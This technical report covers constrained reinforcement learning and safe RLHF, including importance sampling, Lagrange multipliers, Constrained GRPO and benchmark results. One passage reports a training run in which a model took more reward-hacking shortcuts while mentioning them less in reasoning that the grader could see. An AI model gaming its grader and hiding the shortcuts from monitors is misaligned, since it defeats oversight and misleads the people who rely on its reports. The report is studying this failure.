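If failures are too rare to measure, a simulator can produce them more often. This is importance sampling again, with weights that correct for a change in the environment rather than in the policy.

Suppose the courier has an accident only when a car pulls out in front of him. In the simulator this happens on 5 per cent of deliveries and leads to an accident 80 per cent of the time, so the accident rate is 0.04. The designer changes the simulator so that a car pulls out on half of all deliveries. Each accident then counts as 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 of an accident. The average is still 0.04, but the variance per delivery drops from 0.0384 to 0.0024, so 100 simulated deliveries estimate the accident rate as precisely as 1,600 did before.

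Making cars pull out even more often can make the estimate much worse. Suppose that a tenth of the accidents are skids that happen when no car pulls out, and the designer, unaware of them, has cars pull out on 99 per cent of deliveries. A skid now appears about once in 24,000 deliveries and counts as 95 accidents, so the variance is ten times higher than with ordinary sampling. Most batches contain no skids, so they give a rate of about 0.036, which is a tenth too low, and look very precise. *Enhanced Importance Sampling through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows* (2025) warns of the same danger when a system can fail in several ways and the sampling distribution misses the less likely ones.

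With continuous quantities, the variance of the estimate can even be infinite. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (Lorek, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) studies failure probabilities between about one in a million and one in a thousand. Suppose the strength of a wind gust follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and a gust above 4 causes a failure. A natural choice of sampling distribution is the normal distribution that best fits the failures, which has a variance of about 0.05. But its tail is so thin that the largest gusts get enormous weights, which makes the variance of the estimate infinite. The sampling distribution needs a variance above 1/2 to avoid this. Lorek and colleagues extend this condition to mixtures of normal distributions in many dimensions and enforce it while they fit the mixture. They stress that a finite variance can still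 be too large for the estimate to be useful.

They also deal with a *cold start*, when there are no failures to fit. If failures have a probability of one in a million, 10,000 ordinary runs contain none 99 per cent of the time. Their method first keeps the runs that come closest to failing, moves the sampling distribution towards them, and repeats this until failures appear. They quote the statistician Art Owen, who calls importance sampling "the hardest variance reduction method to use well."

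Engineers mostly use importance sampling to test finished systems. For example, *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) applies it to an aircraft system that prevents collisions with the ground. Using it during training is harder because every policy update changes how failures happen. Lam and Meesena describe this as circular, since good sampling requires knowing the best policy, which in turn requires good sampling to find. One answer is to redesign the sampling at each update as if the current policy were already the best one.

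They show that even this may not be enough. In one example, training has to find a threshold that a normally distributed quantity very rarely exceeds. If the threshold is too low, the quantity exceeds it so much more often that the penalty's gradient is huge, while above the right value the gradient is close to 1. Starting from 0 with a step size of 0.0001, the first update overshoots to 5.4. From there each update moves the threshold back by at most about 0.0001, so moving back by 1 takes at least 10,000 updates. A step size of 0.00001 avoids the jump but makes the whole run slow.

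Lam and Meesena's remedy is a *safe start*, a starting point where the rare event is already at least as unlikely as it should be at the solution. In the example, every safe start they tried led reliably to the right threshold once they tuned the step size. They still needed importance sampling, because ordinary sampling required batches 10,000 times larger to be equally stable. For the courier, a safe start would mean riding slowly at first and speeding up gradually. His risk changes too gently with speed for this to matter much. It could matter more for a car, whose risk of leaving the road can rise very steeply with speed.

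### What it takes to rule out any violation

Theorists ask how many rollouts are enough for any problem of a given size. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, answer this for problems with finitely many states and actions, using these quantities:

- S is the number of states and A is the number of actions.
- H is the number of steps in an episode. Each step has a reward and a cost between 0 and 1.
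- ε is the largest permitted shortfall in total expected reward.
- ζ is the Slater constant, which is the limit minus the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve.

Relaxed feasibility also tolerates a violation of up to ε, while strict feasibility tolerates none. Both guarantees hold with high probability. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the numbers of episodes are

relaxed: SAH³/ε²

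strict: SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²)

The relaxed bound is the same as for an unconstrained problem. The strict bound is larger by a factor of H²/ζ². If the courier's episode is a day of ten deliveries, H is 10. If his limit is 0.4 accidents a day and always riding slowly causes 0.1, ζ is the difference, 0.3, and the factor is 100/0.09, or about 1,100. If the authority halves the limit to 0.2, ζ drops to 0.1 and the factor rises to 10,000.

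The extra factor comes from the reward lost by keeping a safety margin. Vaswani and colleagues explain it with a choice between two actions. One earns a reward of H, but its cost is over the limit by ζ. The other earns nothing, and its cost is under the limit by ζ. The best policy within the limit chooses each half the time and earns H/2. Now suppose the measured cost of the safe action is too high by a small amount e. To stay within the limit according to this measurement, the policy must choose the safe action with probability ζ/(2ζ − e), which is about 1/2 + e/(4ζ). This loses about He/(4ζ) in reward.

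To lose no more than ε, the learner must measure the cost to within about εζ/H, whereas relaxed feasibility requires measuring it only to within about ε. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of rollouts, so measuring the cost H/ζ times more precisely takes H²/ζ² times as many rollouts.

Liu and colleagues obtain both guarantees from the same primal-dual algorithm. For relaxed feasibility they loosen the limit by ε/2, and for strict feasibility they tighten it by ζε/(2H). If the courier's ε is 0.1, his limit of 0.4 accidents a day becomes 0.45 under relaxed feasibility and 0.3985 under strict feasibility. Estimating his average daily accidents with a standard error equal to the shift takes about 150 days in the relaxed case and 170,000 in the strict case.

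The two bounds therefore apply to different tolerances and give no reason to prefer penalties to constraints, since a constrained method achieves both bounds. A designer who trains with a penalty and then demands zero violation also has to measure the cost precisely enough to confirm that the policy meets that demand.

No algorithm can avoid the extra factor in the worst case. Vaswani and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for learners that can query a simulator for the outcome of any action in any state. Their bounds count these queries and replace H with 1/(1 − γ). Liu and colleagues' learner has to reach each state by acting, but the lower bound still applies, because a learner with the simulator could generate the same episodes.

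A particular problem can require far fewer rollouts than the worst case. In the two-action example, a safe policy earns nothing, so each unit of margin can reduce the reward by up to H/ζ, which is 33 for the courier. He loses only 4.44 per unit, because riding slowly still earns 0.6 per delivery. By the same reasoning, he needs about 4.44², or 20, times as many rollouts, instead of 1,100 times as many. The designer may not know ζ in advance, but Vaswani and colleagues show that a learner can estimate it to within a factor of two, using additional queries whose number grows as 1/ζ².

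The pattern also holds in other settings. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) represents states by features, so its bounds depend on the number of features instead of the number of states. The method works with any sufficiently accurate solver for unconstrained problems, and the strict bound is again larger by 1/((1 − γ)²ζ²). For long-run averages, strict feasibility adds a factor of 1/ζ² in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025). With several limits, strict feasibility may require even more rollouts. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) gives bounds that grow in proportion to the number of limits under relaxed feasibility and to the cube of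 that number under strict feasibility. These are upper bounds, so a better analysis might reduce the cubic growth.

Strict feasibility in these theorems applies to the policy that the learner returns, and the learner may exceed the limit while it collects data. Liu and colleagues' algorithm subtracts a bonus from the estimated cost of actions it has rarely tried, so that it will explore them. It returns a random mixture of all the policies it used during training. The algorithm also builds an explicit model of the transitions, which the policy-gradient methods in earlier sections do not. The guarantees for those methods are much weaker, and the Policy Gradient Penalty method needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ rollouts even under relaxed feasibility. With ε = 0.1, 1/ε⁶ is 10,000 times as large as 1/ε², which is about the factor by which strict feasibility would increase the courier's rollouts under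 the halved limit.

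## Penalties and constraints in training language models

A language model completes one rollout when it answers a prompt or, if it works as an agent, when it finishes a run of reasoning and tool calls. The courier's employer can count accidents, but developers of language models usually need a *grader* to turn an answer into a reward and a cost. Some graders are programs that, for example, compare an answer with the known solution to a mathematics problem or check whether an agent has deleted a file. Others are neural networks trained on human judgements.

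To train such a network, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. They then fit a score R so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^(−[R(A) − R(B)]))

This is the Bradley–Terry model. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every score would fit the data equally well. If the score is a reward, this shift doesn't change the best policy. But a limit on a learned cost has no meaning until someone decides which score counts as harmless.

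### The penalty on divergence from a reference model

Training usually starts from a *reference model*, which has already learned to follow instructions by imitating examples. The standard objective in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) subtracts a penalty for moving away from it:

E[r(x, y)] − β·D(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. TRPO uses the same measure to limit how much a single update changes the policy, but here the reference model stays fixed throughout training. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues write in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) that the penalty preserves the quality of the language and stops the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. The penalty is easy to estimate because D is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over the policy's answers, and both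 models give the probability of an answer.

If the policy could be any probability distribution over answers, the best one would be

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x)·e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r and substitute the result into the objective. For each prompt, the objective becomes β·log Z(x) − β·D(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest when π equals π*.

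Suppose the courier rides fast on 20 per cent of deliveries under the reference policy. A fast delivery earns 0.4 more than a slow one, so the formula multiplies the odds of riding fast by e^(0.4/β).

| β | Best p | Divergence from p = 0.2 | Accident rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.015 | 0.034 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.109 | 0.046 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.474 | 0.068 |
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0.094 |

Each β corresponds to a limit on divergence. The policy for β = 0.4 has the highest reward of any policy with a divergence of at most 0.109, since a policy with more reward within this limit would also have a higher penalised objective. β is the Lagrange multiplier of the limit, the rate at which the highest achievable reward rises as the limit is raised. A fixed β works here because the divergence is strictly convex in p, so each β has a single best policy.

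However, the budget for a given β depends on the rewards. If a developer doubled all rewards, β = 0.4 would have the effect that 0.2 has now, and the divergence would rise from 0.109 to 0.474. Two projects with the same β may therefore allow very different amounts of change.

The divergence penalty does not directly limit accidents. With β = 0.2, the courier's accident rate is 0.068, well over the limit of 0.04. Adding a linear penalty on accidents changes the factor on the odds to e^((0.4 − 0.09λ)/β), and λ = 2.90 then gives p = 1/3. The divergence penalty breaks the tie between policies, as the entropy bonus did earlier, so a fixed λ can now single out this policy, although the developer still has to find the right value. Small errors in λ matter little unless β is very small. Here, λ = 2.5 gives an accident rate of 0.044 and λ = 3 gives 0.039.

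### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Dai, Pan and colleagues brought the constrained approach to language models in *Safe RLHF* (2023). They train a reward model on judgements of which answer is more helpful and a cost model on judgements of which is more harmful. The policy then maximises the usual objective while a Lagrange multiplier keeps the average cost under a limit. Using two models lets the developer decide once, when setting the limit, how much harm a helpful answer may do. If people gave only one overall judgement, each of them would have to make that decision.

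*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses constraints to protect against errors in the reward itself. A reward model only approximates human preferences, so beyond some point a policy can raise its score while its answers get worse. For rewards that combine several learned scores, the method sets a threshold for each score and adjusts the weights with multipliers during training.

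*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) classifies constrained methods by how they train the policy between multiplier updates. Safe RLHF takes a few gradient steps. *Multi-shot* methods train the policy almost to its optimum each time, which takes a lot of computation for a large model. *One-shot* methods use the formula for π* to find the multiplier before training the policy, but a real network may not be able to represent π*.

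Like other simple primal-dual methods, the few-step approach has no guarantee for the final policy. Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a simple game in which the distance from the solution grows at every update. If the product of step size and slope is 0.1, the distance grows by half a per cent per update, or about 145-fold over 1,000 updates.

Their remedy is an optimistic method related to OPG-PD. Each cycle has four steps:

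1. Predict the next policy, using the last predicted multiplier.
2. Predict the next multiplier, using the last predicted policy.
3. Update the actual policy against the predicted multiplier.
4. Update the actual multiplier using the costs of the predicted policy.

Li and colleagues prove that the final policy converges to the best policy if it can be any distribution over answers. For a neural network, it converges to a neighbourhood of the best policy, whose size depends on estimation errors and on what the network can represent. They assume bounded rewards, a policy that stays strictly within every limit, and a reference model that gives every answer a positive probability. Each cycle involves two policy updates instead of one.

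Oscillation is less of a problem in ordinary RLHF than in their game, which leaves out the divergence penalty. The curvature of that penalty damps the oscillation. In the earlier primal-dual run, the courier's p kept swinging between 0 and about 0.67. With the same start and step sizes, but with a divergence penalty of β = 0.2 added, p goes from 0.50 to 0.62, 0.53, 0.43, 0.37, 0.35 and 0.34 in six updates. The damping weakens as β shrinks, so an optimistic method should help most when β is small or zero.

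### Setting the weight without retraining the model

A developer can also leave the model's parameters unchanged and choose among its answers. In *Best-of-N* sampling, the model writes N answers to each prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. In Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), Chittepu and colleagues use r − λc as the score and calculate λ from a limit on average cost.

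With the formula for π*, the developer only has to search for one number, λ. For each λ, the best policy is the reference model reweighted by e^((r − λc)/β), and its average cost never increases as λ rises. The developer samples several answers to each of a set of calibration prompts and scores them once. A binary search then tests values of λ by reweighting these same answers. In the courier's case with β = 0.2, the search might try λ = 4 (accident rate 0.031), 2 (0.049) and 3 (0.039) before settling on 2.90.

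Chittepu and colleagues prove that the estimated λ approaches the correct value as the numbers of prompts and answers grow, but their bound is too loose to be useful in practice. Even if all scores lie between −1 and 1, β is 1 and the search stops at λ = 1, the bound's term for sampling answers only falls to 0.1 with about 240 million answers per prompt.

The calculation also assumes that the system samples from the reweighted policy, which Best-of-N only approximates. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, not the differences between them. If the courier draws eight proposals from his reference policy and takes the one with the highest score, he rides fast 83 per cent of the time for any λ below 4.44 and almost never for any λ above it. A language model's answers have many different scores, so the model's behaviour should change more gradually as λ increases.

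Chittepu and colleagues tested two models with about 3 billion parameters each. For both, the average cost exceeded the limit when λ was below the calculated value, and raising λ above that value reduced helpfulness unnecessarily. The calculated value for the Llama model was 0.6. On 1,024 test prompts scored by two separate models, Best-of-N with this λ achieved the best trade-off among the methods that leave the parameters unchanged. Safe RLHF, which retrains the model, did better.

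A second evaluation, in which GPT-4o-mini rated the same answers from 1 to 10, was less favourable. Best-of-N scored about the same on harmlessness with λ = 0, 0.6 and 2. Chittepu and colleagues argue that GPT-4o-mini's ratings conflate helpfulness and harmlessness, since the two had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the scoring models. This may partly explain the result, but its harmlessness ratings did improve with λ for another method, which steers the model token by token. Reranking may therefore have lowered the learned cost without making the answers much less harmful.

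### How group normalisation changes a multiplier

Many developers now train language models with *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). Like the leave-one-out method described earlier, GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt and needs no critic. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen et al., 2026) shows that this division can interfere with a Lagrange multiplier.

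The obvious way to add a constraint is to combine reward and cost into S = λ_R·R − λ_C·C and standardise S within the group. In the version that Girgis and colleagues use, the weights are positive and add up to 1. Let σ_R, σ_C and σ_S be the standard deviations of reward, cost and combined score in the group. Dividing by σ_S has the same effect as standardising reward and cost separately and then giving the cost the weight

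λ_C·σ_C/σ_S

instead of λ_C. This *effective multiplier* depends on which answers happen to be in the group.

Two groups of four answers each contain one answer that breaks a rule and has a cost of 1. A correct answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong answer has a reward of 0. All four answers in the first group are correct. Only two in the second group are correct, including the one that breaks the rule.

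| λ_C | Effective multiplier, all correct | Effective multiplier, two correct | Separate standardisation, either group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.009 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

When all answers are correct, only the cost varies, and dividing by σ_S cancels λ_C. The rule-breaking answer gets an advantage of −1.73 whether λ_C is 0.01 or 0.5. The algorithm that adjusts λ_C therefore cannot change how strongly this group discourages violations. Likewise, when all answers have the same cost, the reward's effective multiplier is 1, however small λ_R is.

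With several constraints, changing one multiplier also changes σ_S and so rescales the reward and every other cost. Girgis and colleagues derive the size of this effect from the covariance between each cost and the combined score. Their method, Constrained GRPO, avoids it by standardising reward and each cost separately before applying the weights:

advantage = λ_R·(R − mean R)/σ_R − λ_C·(C − mean C)/σ_C

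Some competition between the weights remains, because they still add up to 1.

Separate standardisation also introduces a distortion. As Girgis and colleagues acknowledge, it does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. The weight on one violation, in the original units, is λ_C/σ_C. This is 2λ_C if half the answers in a group break the rule, 2.3λ_C if one in four does and 4.1λ_C if one in sixteen does. Rare violations therefore count for more. The multiplier can compensate for this on average, because its update uses the unstandardised violation rate, but it cannot correct the differences between groups. A group without violations, like the courier's accident-free batches, gives neither version any information about cost.

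### Grid world, driving and mathematics

Girgis and colleagues first tested the two versions in a 10 × 10 grid world, where an agent must reach a goal without stepping on lava or letting its battery run low. Both violation rates had a limit of 0.01, and training lasted 512,000 episodes with each of five random seeds. With the combined score, both rates dropped almost to zero early and stayed there, although the learned multipliers were small. With separate standardisation, the agent used the permitted violations to reach the goal more often, and the results varied less between seeds. When they fixed the weights instead, a lava weight of 0.01 was enough to make the combined version avoid lava almost entirely. This would be expected if many groups are like the first one in the table.

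In the driving experiment, a 3-billion-parameter model that takes in images and text planned four seconds of driving at a time. Three separate constraints required 99 per cent of plans to avoid at-fault collisions, to stay on the drivable area and to keep to the right direction of travel. The reward covered progress, comfort and similar qualities. A scene's overall benchmark score is zero if the car breaks one of these rules or ignores a traffic light. Stage 1 of the benchmark uses real scenes, and stage 2 uses synthetic ones in which the car starts from a disturbed position.

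| Method | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Progress | Overall, stage 1 | Overall, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.953 | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO, overall score as reward | 0.897 | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.612 | 0.381 |
| GRPO, tuned fixed weights, combined | 0.887 | 0.643 | 0.967 | 0.463 | 0.350 |
| GRPO, tuned fixed weights, separate | 0.932 | 0.765 | 0.890 | 0.623 | 0.385 |
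| Constrained GRPO, combined | 0.955 | 0.887 | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO, separate | 0.957 | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |
| PPO with multipliers | 0.986 | 0.891 | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.536 |

*The first three result columns are for stage 1.*

Separate standardisation helped with both fixed and adjustable weights. In stage 1, however, replacing fixed weights with multipliers helped more, raising the overall score by 0.28 for the combined version and 0.15 for the separate one. The tuned weights put 80 per cent of the total weight on staying in the drivable area, but the policies still left it more often than before training.

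The combined version had the opposite problem from the one in the grid world. Its multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to the maximum and the weight on the reward fell almost to zero, yet the car kept making more progress and missed the target for staying on the road. This was probably because in many groups the plans all stayed on the road or all left it, so the reward kept its full effect.

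Using the overall score as the reward made the policy worse than it was before training. Girgis and colleagues call this a hard constraint, because any violation reduces the reward to zero, and they call their own limits soft. In this report's terms, their hard constraint is a very severe penalty on each run, and their soft limits are limits on the average. The severe penalty gives little guidance when most plans fail, because a plan that breaks one rule gets the same zero as a plan that breaks three.

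Neither version of Constrained GRPO met the 99 per cent targets for avoiding collisions and staying within the drivable area on these test scenes, which are harder than most. PPO with multipliers, which trains a critic, caused fewer collisions and had the best overall score of the trained policies in stage 2. The results are therefore good evidence that multipliers work better than fixed weights in this task, but not that GRPO works better than PPO.

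In the third experiment, language models of three sizes solved school mathematics problems. Training rewarded short answers and treated correctness, format and giving a whole number as constraints. GDPO, a recent method that also standardises each reward separately, served as a comparison without explicit constraints.

| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPO | 62.9% (297 tokens) | 77.0% (330) | 76.8% (127) |
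| Constrained GRPO, combined | 64.0% (247) | 75.1% (335) | 73.1% (120) |
| Constrained GRPO, separate | 71.2% (293) | 80.2% (350) | 88.7% (257) |
| PPO with multipliers | 60.4% (347) | 64.2% (753) | 89.1% (328) |

*Each entry gives the share of correct answers and the average length.*

The difference is clearest in the largest model. With the combined score, its answers shrank to 120 tokens and it solved fewer problems than the 3-billion-parameter model. With separate standardisation, its answers were about twice as long and it solved 89 per cent of the problems.

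### When the measured cost is not the real one

All these methods act on the grader's output, so any harm the grader misses affects neither a penalty nor a constraint. Suppose the courier reports his own accidents and leaves out half of them. A limit of 0.04 on the reported accident rate then allows p to rise to 0.78, where the true rate is 0.08. Under a fixed penalty with λ = 5, he rode slowly when every accident counted, but with half of them unreported he always rides fast, and his true rate is 0.10. Training can also make the reports less accurate, since hiding an accident lowers the measured cost as much as avoiding it.

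A similar problem arises in training robots that follow natural-language instructions. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot policy inside a learned video model, which predicts the camera image after each action, so no robot has to crash during training. One network estimates success from the predicted frames, and another estimates the probability of touching an obstacle. The method standardises reward and cost separately, as Constrained GRPO does, and limits the average of the 16 highest contact probabilities in each run to 0.2.

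In simulation, the robot completed its task without a collision in 53 per cent of runs, compared with 45 per cent for the best earlier method. With obstacles in new positions, the lead shrank to 0.1 percentage points. On a real robot, the average over five tasks was 70 per cent, though from a modest number of trials. The results also depended heavily on the multiplier's starting value, because training lasted only 20 to 100 updates and the multiplier had little time to adjust. On one task, the rate of safe success was 38 per cent with a starting value of 0.1, 58 per cent with 0.2 and 26 per cent with 0.6.

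The average predicted cost at the chosen checkpoint was 0.101, about half the limit. With the chosen starting value, the robot finished the job but still touched an obstacle in 16 per cent of runs on that task. These results do not contradict each other, because the first is a prediction and the second is a count of actual contact. *SafeDojo* warns that meeting the limit on predicted contact does not show that the robot meets the original limit in use.

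Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the training itself made the measurement worse. The grader could see the model's written reasoning, so the pressure against shortcuts (ways to get a high score without doing the task properly) also applied to what the model wrote about them.

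During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. Someone who read only the reasoning might have wrongly concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed about the same. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions, although two runs are little evidence of how large the effect would be elsewhere.

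A hard limit on the same measurement would have had the same weakness. A model can meet a limit of zero mentioned shortcuts by never mentioning them, and a Lagrange multiplier would then fall because the number of mentions had fallen. If the grader has no access to the reasoning, the reasoning remains useful as a separate check. Reducing the shortcuts themselves still requires the grader to detect them in the finished work.

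## Experiments that compare the methods, and the trade-offs they show

Most published comparisons use simulated robots, because a program can count every collision and a crash does no harm. Ray, Achiam and Amodei released the first widely used set of such tasks, Safety Gym, in 2019. They compared CPO, which builds the limit into every update, with versions of PPO and TRPO that only add a Lagrange multiplier. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) describes the Lagrangian versions as competitive. Belouadah and colleagues cite that study as evidence that methods using only ordinary gradients can match or beat methods like CPO.

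Ray and colleagues also observed that safety requirements tend to saturate. Once a system meets the threshold, lowering the cost further makes it no safer. A limit reflects this, but a linear penalty keeps rewarding reductions in cost below the threshold.

In 2020, Stooke and colleagues set a new best result on Safety Gym with their PID multiplier. A successor to Safety Gym, *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), includes both navigation tasks and running robots with speed limits. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the two benchmarks made PPO-Lagrangian (PPO with a multiplier) a common baseline.

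PPO-Lagrangian takes little programming but still needs tuning. *Safety-Gymnasium* warns that a high starting multiplier can keep the robot from completing its task, while a low one delays the search for safe policies. A high learning rate for the multiplier causes oscillation, and a low one slows training. *Lagrangian Methods*, in the documentation of the widely used OmniSafe library, says that users often struggle to find a compromise. The example settings in *Lagrangian Methods* from SafePO, another library, are a cost limit of 25 per episode, a starting multiplier of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.035. With these settings, cost has almost no effect on the policy at first.

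### Fixed against automatically updated multipliers

Spoor and colleagues measured how much it helps to update the multiplier automatically. On four navigation tasks with a cost limit of 25, they trained PPO with a wide range of fixed multipliers, using ten random seeds for each, and plotted return and cost against the multiplier. They defined the best fixed multiplier as the one at which the average cost crosses 25. The best multiplier differed between tasks, and only values close to it gave a high return within the limit.

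The ordinary automatic update matched the best fixed multiplier on the Circle and Goal tasks and beat it on the other two, Button and Push. This is surprising because the automatic update is only supposed to find the right multiplier. Spoor and colleagues attribute the difference to how differently training proceeds under the two methods. One plausible reason is that a multiplier starting near zero lets the robot learn the task before cost matters much, whereas a fixed one discourages risky exploration from the first update. The averages may also mask differences between seeds. As with the courier near λ = 4.44, runs with the same fixed multiplier can end in very different policies, and their average cost can meet the limit even if few of the policies are good.

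The automatic updates often oscillated. PID control reduced the oscillation when its settings suited the task, but it was not consistently better. Spoor and colleagues conclude that it makes stability depend on the choice of settings. They compare the two update rules partly by the best performance each reached during training. A developer can deploy the policy as it was at that point, but should first measure its performance again on fresh rollouts.

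### Correcting for the steepness of the constraint

In CSPO, Belouadah and colleagues add a correction to the multiplier that depends on how quickly the cost changes with the policy's parameters. Let g be the violation, J_C − d, and let ‖∇g‖ be the length of its gradient. To a first approximation, the shortest step back to the limit has length g/‖∇g‖. A steep constraint therefore needs a small step and a flat one needs a large step. CSPO gives the cost a weight of

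λ + α·[g]₊/‖∇g‖²

where α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the violation that the correction aims to remove. The second term works like the proportional term of a PID controller, but its strength adapts to the slope and it acts only above the limit. Because it vanishes for any policy within the limit, it does not change the solutions of the constrained problem.

At p = 0.5, the courier's accident rate is 0.015 over the limit and changes by 0.09 per unit of p, so the shortest step back to the limit is 0.015/0.09 ≈ 0.167, to p = 1/3. With CSPO's correction and α = 0.85, p goes from 0.50 to 0.76, 0.62, 0.49, 0.40, 0.36 and 0.34, with almost no overshoot, whereas it kept swinging in the earlier primal-dual run. It rises at first because the correction alone outweighs the reward gradient only when the violation exceeds 0.4 × 0.09/α, or about 0.042. With α = 0.3, p still drops to 0.01 before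 recovering.

Belouadah and colleagues prove that an idealised version of CSPO takes on the order of 1/ε⁶ updates to approach a point where no small change improves the solution. That point may not be the best policy. They acknowledge that the method relies on accurate cost gradients. In a network with many parameters, noise makes the estimated gradient longer than the true one, so the correction is too weak. They clip and smooth the steepness estimate to keep it stable.

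The experiments compared CSPO with eleven other methods on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, five with running or swimming robots and four with navigation. The cost limit was 25, and each method had five seeds and 10 million steps per run. The table gives the return on five of the tasks, with the cost in brackets. Both figures average the middle half of the results from the last 100 of 500 epochs (rounds of data collection and training). APPO combines a multiplier with a quadratic penalty, and EPO is the method whose penalty changes shape with distance from the limit.

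| Task | CSPO | APPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PID multiplier | EPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 23.8 (23.7) | 23.1 (24.3) | 21.8 (22.0) | 6.4 (25.1) | 20.2 (24.6) |
| CarGoal | 27.1 (24.0) | 26.0 (25.0) | 27.7 (26.8) | 6.2 (24.6) | 25.1 (25.2) |
| Ant | 3,232 (24.5) | 2,961 (24.5) | 3,134 (24.3) | 3,190 (25.3) | 2,755 (13.9) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,008 (15.5) | 1,771 (23.1) | 1,841 (24.6) | 2,798 (24.2) | 2,102 (10.9) |
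| Hopper | 1,692 (7.1) | 1,230 (23.6) | 607 (22.6) | 1,579 (21.4) | 1,340 (12.1) |

On all four navigation tasks, CSPO had the highest return of any method that met the limit, though some of the margins were small, and on PointGoal CSPO's confidence interval overlapped with APPO's. On HalfCheetah, however, two methods had higher returns than CSPO while staying within the limit. The PID multiplier's return was 39 per cent higher, and that of FOCOPS, another first-order method, was 43 per cent higher.

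EPO usually stayed within the cost limit, but it earned less reward than CSPO on every task except HalfCheetah. IPO, which uses a logarithmic barrier, exceeded the limit on all four navigation tasks, and CPO exceeded it on three. A strict cut-off at 25 also affects the ranking. PPO-Lagrangian earned more reward than CSPO on CarGoal but counts as unsafe because its cost was 26.8, even though the confidence interval (±2.0) includes 25.

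Belouadah and colleagues also measured how many epochs a method took to get back under the limit after a violation, and how many epochs it spent over the limit.

| Task | CSPO | APPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal | 3.1 (66) | 4.1 (116) | 7.1 (112) |
| CarGoal | 4.2 (117) | 4.4 (135) | 7.2 (141) |
| Ant | 5.2 (123) | 4.6 (139) | 14.0 (122) |
| HalfCheetah | 8.2 (40) | 3.2 (84) | 26.3 (110) |
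| Hopper | 2.3 (13) | 3.0 (129) | 20.7 (83) |

*Each entry gives the average number of epochs to recover, with the number of epochs over the limit in brackets.*

CSPO recovered faster than PPO-Lagrangian on all nine tasks, and on seven of them its returns before and after recovery were within 1 per cent of each other. APPO recovered faster than CSPO on Ant, Humanoid and HalfCheetah. By design, CSPO takes smaller steps where the constraint is steep. On Humanoid, it took 6.2 epochs to recover in steep regions and 2.3 in flat ones. CSPO did not eliminate violations, and on CarGoal it was over the limit for at least 23 per cent of the run.

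Unequal tuning makes it harder to tell how much of this comes from the correction itself. Belouadah and colleagues used α = 0.3 for navigation and 0.85 for the other tasks, but ran PPO-Lagrangian with SafePO's example settings on every task. The PID multiplier had earlier succeeded on Safety Gym, so its return of 6.4 on PointGoal suggests that its settings suited this task badly. A rule that sets α automatically gave similar safety but no consistent gain in return. CSPO was less sensitive than PPO-Lagrangian to the multiplier's starting value and learning rate, although a starting value of 0.1 still made CSPO too cautious.

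### Adapting the multiplier during deployment

A multiplier can also keep changing after training, as in the method of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, study a transformer that improves on a new task by using a record of its own attempts as input, while its parameters stay fixed. A second output predicts the immediate cost of each action, and the system multiplies the action's probability by e^(−λ × predicted cost), where λ is the multiplier. It starts at zero for every new task, and the usual multiplier rule updates it after each episode.

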